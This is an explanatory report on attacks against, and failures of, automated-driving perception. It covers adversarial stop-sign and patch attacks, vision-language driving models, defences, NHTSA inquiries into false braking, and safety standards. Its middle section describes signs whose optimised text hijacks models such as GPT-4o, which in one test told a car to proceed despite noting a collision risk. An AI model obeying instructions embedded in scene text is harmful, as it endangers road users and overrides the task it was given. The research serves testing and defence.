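When Wang and colleagues redesigned the stop-sign attacks around the stretch of road where the car has to decide to brake, the share of runs in which the car ran the sign rose by about 70 percentage points. Even without a redesign, an earlier attack that used a printed T-shirt to hide a pedestrian caused collisions in 47% of runs. The results for the original stop-sign attacks also depended on the car's settings. Across several combinations of tracker and braking strength at 35 mph, one of these attacks succeeded in 18% of runs.

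The simulation may also understate the danger, because it dropped detections at random. Successive frames from a real camera look almost alike, so misses probably come in runs, and a tracker drops an object after a long run of misses.

Tests on commercial cars gave mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They built patterns that hid signs from publicly available detectors and tried them on the cars, in 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. Two combinations, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, succeeded in all three attempts, and the other 28 never succeeded.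 The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the papers that introduced the attacks, which tested them on academic models the patterns had not been built to fool.

These researchers also found that three of the four cars stored the locations of signs they had detected. The researchers showed a parked car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. The car treated the sign as present until it had passed that spot. This memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. A pattern with a 90% chance of hiding a real sign each time will hide it all ten times in 35% of approaches. A fake sign with a 10% chance of being detected each time will be detected at least once in 65% of approaches.

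However, memory does not explain which cars resisted. The only car without memory resisted every attack, and the car fooled by two attacks had memory. A simpler explanation is that patterns designed for a public detector often fail on a different, unknown one. The tests took place at 5 mph in sunshine and recorded what the car displayed to the driver, so they do not show what a car would do at higher speeds.

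These studies show that a detector's error rate is a poor measure of danger and can overstate or understate it. They concern systems with separate modules. A policy that steers from the current image alone, like those Boloor and colleagues attacked, has no tracker to compensate for a few bad frames.

### Vision-language models and text in the scene

Misleading patterns can also fool language-based driving models. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) placed optimised images on simulated bus shelters and billboards. Three models recommended the attacker's unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% normally, though the study did not count crashes. The errors lasted six to eight consecutive frames, sampled half a second apart, so a filter that smooths over brief errors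 would not have removed them.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) ran closed-loop tests of LMDrive, a language-based driving model, in CARLA. With misleading road appearances, 77.5% of runs met the attack criterion, compared with 11.25% without them. The tests used only eight cases, each repeated five times, and started the car 5 to 10 metres before the misleading area, which left it little room to recover.

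Attackers can also exploit these models' ability to read text. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes how a handwritten label can make CLIP classify an object as whatever is written on the label. Researchers have traced this to particular parts of CLIP's image encoder that pass written words on to the final decision. Across 99 vision-language models, misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26%.

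Text on a sign can act as a command to a driving system. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) optimised the wording and appearance of signs to change the instructions a model gave a vehicle. They used two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, neither specially trained to drive. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer.

| Test | Model | No sign | With sign |
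|---|---|---|---|
| Street images not used to design the sign | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Street images not used to design the sign | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |

The effect on InternVL2.5 was much smaller than its success rates suggest, because it often gave the unsafe answer even when no sign was present. In the robot test, GPT-4o noted that moving forward could cause a collision but still told the car to proceed because that was the instruction on the sign. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked on street images, which suggests that the model responded to the meaning of the words, not just their shapes.

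All the results in the table come from individual images. Burbano and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test, in which a simulated drone had to choose between a clear roof and one with debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed among the debris in 92% of runs when a sign labeled that roof safe. This shows that misleading text can remain effective as the viewpoint changes, but choosing a roof is a simpler task than driving in traffic.

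*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies scene text that makes a robot's model reason for too long instead of giving it a false command, a delay that can be dangerous in a moving car. *ReasonBreak* (2026) altered the typed navigation commands given to Alpamayo-1.5, not text in the scene. Depending on the target, 44% to 63% of attempts changed the meaning of the model's written reasoning as intended. The collision rate in those successful cases rose by at most 1.4 percentage points, so corrupting the reasoning, like fooling a stop-sign detector, did not reliably affect the driving.

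### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training includes the attack in the training process. For each example, a program searches for the permitted change that most increases the model's error, and training then adjusts the model to reduce that error:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ is the model's weights, L is the error, y is the correct output and E is the average over the training data. Training takes much more computation because of the repeated search. The model may also become less accurate on ordinary images, because it learns to rely less on fine detail that is usually informative. Training protects the model only against changes like those in Δ, so a model trained against small stickers may still fail on a long road patch. Sato and colleagues left adversarial training of lane detectors to future work, and Burbano and colleagues did the same for misleading signs.

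Filtering the image takes less work because it needs no retraining. Sato and colleagues tried five filters, including compression, blurring and added noise. Strong filtering stopped many attacks but also made the car leave its lane on normal roads. At settings that preserved normal driving, the attack still succeeded in 99% to 100% of scenarios.

Another defence is to require agreement between sensors. LiDAR would show that a projected pedestrian has no body, and a detailed map would contradict a false lane line. But a LiDAR unit cost at least $4,000 when Sato and colleagues wrote, and maps need constant upkeep. An error in the car's estimated position can also make a correct lane line disagree with the map and raise a false alarm. The hardest choice is what to do when sensors disagree. A car that brakes only when two sensors agree will ignore many phantoms, but also a real pedestrian detected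 only by the camera.

Nassi and colleagues use four small networks, rather than extra sensors, to check a detected object's light, surface, depth and surroundings. In their tests, the combined system caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real object. It would not stop a dirty road patch, because the patch is a real object with ordinary light and texture.

Checking that an object stays in view helps against brief images. A car that waits half a second before accepting a new object would ignore a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds, but at 50 km/h it would travel 7 metres before it began to brake for a child. Waiting does not protect against a painted line, which stays in view throughout the approach.

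Text needs a different check, because a car has to obey a "road closed" sign but ignore an advertisement that says "turn right". The defence in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) compares the text with the rest of the scene. In a simulated drone landing, it rejected a sign that recommended landing on a roof where people were standing. This works when the scene contradicts the text, but the camera would see nothing to contradict a false "road closed" sign on an empty street.

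### Worst-case and average-case robustness

Tests with weather, dirt or randomly placed objects measure average-case robustness, meaning how often a policy fails under changes drawn from some distribution. Attacks come closer to measuring worst-case robustness, meaning whether any permitted change makes the policy fail. Suppose a black line can lie in 1,000 positions on a bend, and five of them cause a crash. The policy will succeed in about 99.5% of tests with random positions, but an attacker needs to find only one of the five.

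Good average-case results therefore do not imply safety against an attacker. The steering policy that Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained on corrupted images completed every run with real glare, raindrops and mud, but nobody searched for the most harmful arrangement of mud. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested physical patches against four planners on one NAVSIM recording. The planner trained on altered images lost the least, with a 10.2% drop in score, but it remained highly vulnerable when the attacker could change the image pixels directly.

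A policy that withstands every small patch may still fail at dusk, because darkness changes the whole image and the defence did not cover such changes.

A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a crash, which proves that a harmful pattern exists. The 28 combinations that failed against commercial cars show only that those patterns did not work. An attacker who could study a car's own software, as Sato and colleagues could with OpenPilot, might find one that works.

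## False triggers on public roads and the rules for testing them

Cars on public roads also brake for no visible reason, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. The fullest records come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It has investigated Tesla's driver assistance, which the driver must supervise, for needless braking and for failing to detect hazards in poor visibility.

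| | Unexpected braking | Reduced visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 16 February 2022 | 17 October 2024 |
| Cars covered at opening | 416,000 | 2,410,002 |
| Cars covered in 2026 | 695,000 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes at opening | 0 | 4 |
| Crashes in 2026 | 0 | 9 |
| Status | Closed 29 June 2026 | Upgraded 18 March 2026 |

### Braking with nothing ahead

The braking inquiry began with 354 complaints about Model 3 and Model Y cars in nine months. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), owners were using cruise control or other driver assistance at highway speed when the car braked without warning, often several times in one drive. By early May, NHTSA (2022) had received 758 complaints.

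The final count was 1,182 complaints to the regulator and about 25,900 incidents in all, most of them from Tesla's own files. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the summary that closed the inquiry, describes cars typically losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their lane, and many described sunny roads with shadows on them. The cars stayed in their lanes, and drivers typically overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator.

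These complaints are weak evidence that shadows cause the braking. Drivers don't report the many shadows they cross without braking, and sunny highways usually have some, so a shadow could easily be present when a car brakes for another reason. The complaints do resemble the false triggers that researchers produce in simulators, since a shadow on the road is a nuisance feature.

In a follow-up letter, NHTSA (2024) asked Tesla what target the car had detected in each event. The answers could have distinguished perception errors, in which the car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, from planning errors, in which it correctly detects something harmless and brakes anyway. The inquiry's closing summary neither breaks the events down this way nor gives a cause.

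NHTSA found that the timing of incidents in Tesla's data partly matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which is one clue to the cause. In early 2022, Tesla released two software updates to address the braking, and reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the inquiry closed. The updates may well have worked, but complaints had also risen around a recall, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage, so part of the later fall could reflect less public attention.

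NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, and added that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

The second inquiry concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most capable driver assistance system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after cars entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, still with one death, and was examining six more recent incidents.

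The evidence here suggests that perception failed. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its cameras' view had deteriorated or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. These are initial findings, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether the cars have a defect.

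Glare can hide the vehicle ahead from any camera, so such crashes can be explained without a shortcut. The inquiry therefore examines whether the car detects that its view is poor and alerts the driver in time. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update to this warning system might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed at the time. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labelling, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

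NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July 2026, covers both inquiries. In it, NHTSA asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. NHTSA also requested counts of both kinds of error, so Tesla's answers could show whether missed hazards rose as false braking fell. The answers were due by 12 August. The letter is the latest official step in the inquiry, which has so far led to no recall.

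### Driverless services

In March 2025 Zoox, Amazon's self-driving unit, recalled 258 vehicles because their software could cause unexpected hard braking (Claims Journal, 2025). Zoox traced the problem to an April 2024 incident in Las Vegas, when one of its test cars braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. A motorcycle that was apparently trying to overtake the car hit it from behind. Four days later, another motorcycle hit the back of a Zoox test car in San Francisco.

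NHTSA eventually identified four collisions that Zoox vehicles had contributed to, three of which involved injuries. The two cars hit by motorcycles had safety drivers on board, but the recall also covered some of the company's robotaxis, which have no conventional controls, according to The Robot Report. Zoox had already updated the software by November 2024.

Zoox told the regulator that its software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision". This suggests a fault in prediction or planning rather than perception, because the car had evidently detected the cyclist but misjudged the danger. It does not show that the software had learned a spurious correlation. Some caution near a cyclist is right, so the fault may have been that the car responded too strongly.

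Driverless cars have also failed to react when they should have. On 20 June 2026 an unoccupied Zoox vehicle drove into an active fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, then braked hard and tried to steer away. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) notes that there were no cones around the scene at the time. Perception probably failed because of the smoke, though a planner could also have slowed down for the smoke itself.

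Waymo's cars entered closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, six times in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. The company recalled 3,871 robotaxis and kept them off freeways while it worked on a fix (Motor1, *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, 2026). Some of the cars had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November, Waymo issued a second recall over closed freeway lanes, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

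These accounts do not establish whether Waymo's cars failed to detect the closures or detected them and planned a path through anyway. Either fault would put a car in the closed lane, so the cars may not have failed in the same way as PlanT 2.0, which drove at a warning sign once the cones were gone.

### Hazards without a fault

In most of these cases, nothing had broken. The cameras and computers may have worked as designed, but the design was not good enough for the situation. Engineers treat this as a separate problem from component failure, and since 2022 an international standard, ISO 21448, has covered it under the name "safety of the intended functionality". An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor, and separate security standards cover deliberate attacks.

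In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is a circumstance that sets off a hazardous reaction. It does so only because of a weakness in the design, called a functional insufficiency. If a car brakes for a shadow, the shadow is the triggering condition, and the insufficiency is the network's tendency to treat dark edges as obstacles. In NHTSA's July letter, "triggering conditions" instead means the conditions that should activate Tesla's visibility warning.

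Engineers first look for conditions that could make the system fail, using what they know about its sensors, earlier crashes and recorded drives. One such triggering condition is low sun on a wet road, which reflects glare into the camera. The glare can hide a stopped car, and the edge of a bright streak can resemble a lane line or an obstacle. The same condition can therefore cause the vehicle to hit the stopped car, or to brake hard when the road ahead is clear and another vehicle is close behind.

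If the risk is too high, the engineers change the design. They might add radar, make the car slow down in such light, or prevent drivers from using the system in those conditions.

A suitable test of how glare affects braking would use a wetted track with the sun at several heights. The car would drive the same stretch twice, first with a stationary car in the lane and then with the lane empty. It should brake on the first run and carry on normally on the second. Repeating both runs on a dry road and under cloud would show whether glare was responsible for any failure. Adding artificial glare to recorded images allows many more variations, but the glare may look unrealistic. ISO 21448 does not prescribe this test and leaves the manufacturer to choose and justify its tests.

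The manufacturer must decide before testing how often false triggers are acceptable. Suppose it allows needless hard braking at most once in 1,000 hours of driving in low sun on wet roads. If such events occur independently, the car must complete about 3,000 hours in those conditions without one before the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the car meets the limit. The manufacturer also needs a separate limit for missed obstacles, or it could pass by making the car brake less readily. Some risk always remains, and the manufacturer has to argue that it is acceptable and keep monitoring for problems after the car is on sale.

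All of this works for known hazards. Under the standard, manufacturers should also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, including those caused by unsuspected shortcuts. For example, PlanT 2.0 uses the car's own rotation as a sign that the road is clear. This shortcut would be hard to find by listing weather and lighting conditions, because it is unrelated to either.

### What the rules require

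Some regulations include tests in which the vehicle must not react to a harmless object, but they specify only a few objects. Under UN Regulation 131, which covers automatic emergency braking in lorries and buses, the vehicle drives between two parked cars and must neither warn the driver nor brake. The US rule on emergency braking in cars and light trucks, which NHTSA issued in May 2024 with compliance due in September 2029, has a similar test and another with a steel plate on the road, of the kind used to cover trenches.

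A system passes the US tests if its braking adds no more than 0.25 g of deceleration, or about 2.5 m/s². A car that loses 10 mph evenly over three seconds decelerates at 1.5 m/s², so the mildest of the typical Tesla events would be within the limit. The rule also covers only emergency braking, whereas the Tesla complaints concerned braking by cruise control and other driver assistance.

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles since August 2022. One of its tests checks that the vehicle does not brake needlessly for something in its lane that it can drive over, such as a manhole cover. This is closer to what researchers mean by robustness, but the test does not cover steering, or cones and crowds beside the lane.

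The UN's regulation on automated driving systems takes a broader approach. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to a vote that June. The regulation relies on a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough), audits, track and road tests, and monitoring of cars in use. A manufacturer could include paired runs with and without an irrelevant object in its safety case, and an authority could ask for them. But the list of scenarios behind a safety case limits how thorough it can be.

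In the US, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the government does not approve cars before sale. NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls to deal with faults that the standards do not cover. None of these rules requires a general test of whether irrelevant objects change a car's behaviour.

### Why miles and incidents reveal little

In a post quoted in NHTSA's July letter, Tesla wrote that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. NHTSA asked Tesla whether the statement was accurate. The inference is doubtful, because more recordings of the same kind did not stop policies from copying past actions.

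Driving many miles is also a slow way to find a shortcut. Suppose a car meets cones beside an open lane once every 10,000 miles and swerves for them one time in 100. It will swerve about once per million miles, and it has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without swerving for them at all. A 95% chance of seeing at least one swerve requires about 300 encounters, or three million miles of ordinary driving. A test track could produce the same number of encounters in 300 runs. If one swerve in 1,000 causes a crash, the shortcut adds only one crash per billion miles, far too few to stand out among crashes with other causes.

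Incident counts depend on who reports and why. The braking inquiry collected thousands of incidents and no crashes, so a record of crashes alone would have missed the problem. The visibility inquiry counts a crash in poor visibility if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds beforehand. This is a sensible way to collect cases, but it does not show that FSD caused them. The regulator also had to ask Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which is needed to turn the counts into rates. The public knows even less than the regulator because redactions limit what it can learn from federal filings. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deadly crashes in these filings.

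Even a complete count of false triggers would mix different causes and software versions. Braking caused by a shadow, a wrong speed limit on the car's map or a misjudged cyclist may produce the same entry in a table, and a software update can remove one cause while adding another. To find out which feature triggered the braking, an engineer needs the sensor data from the event and a way to rerun the same software with that feature removed.
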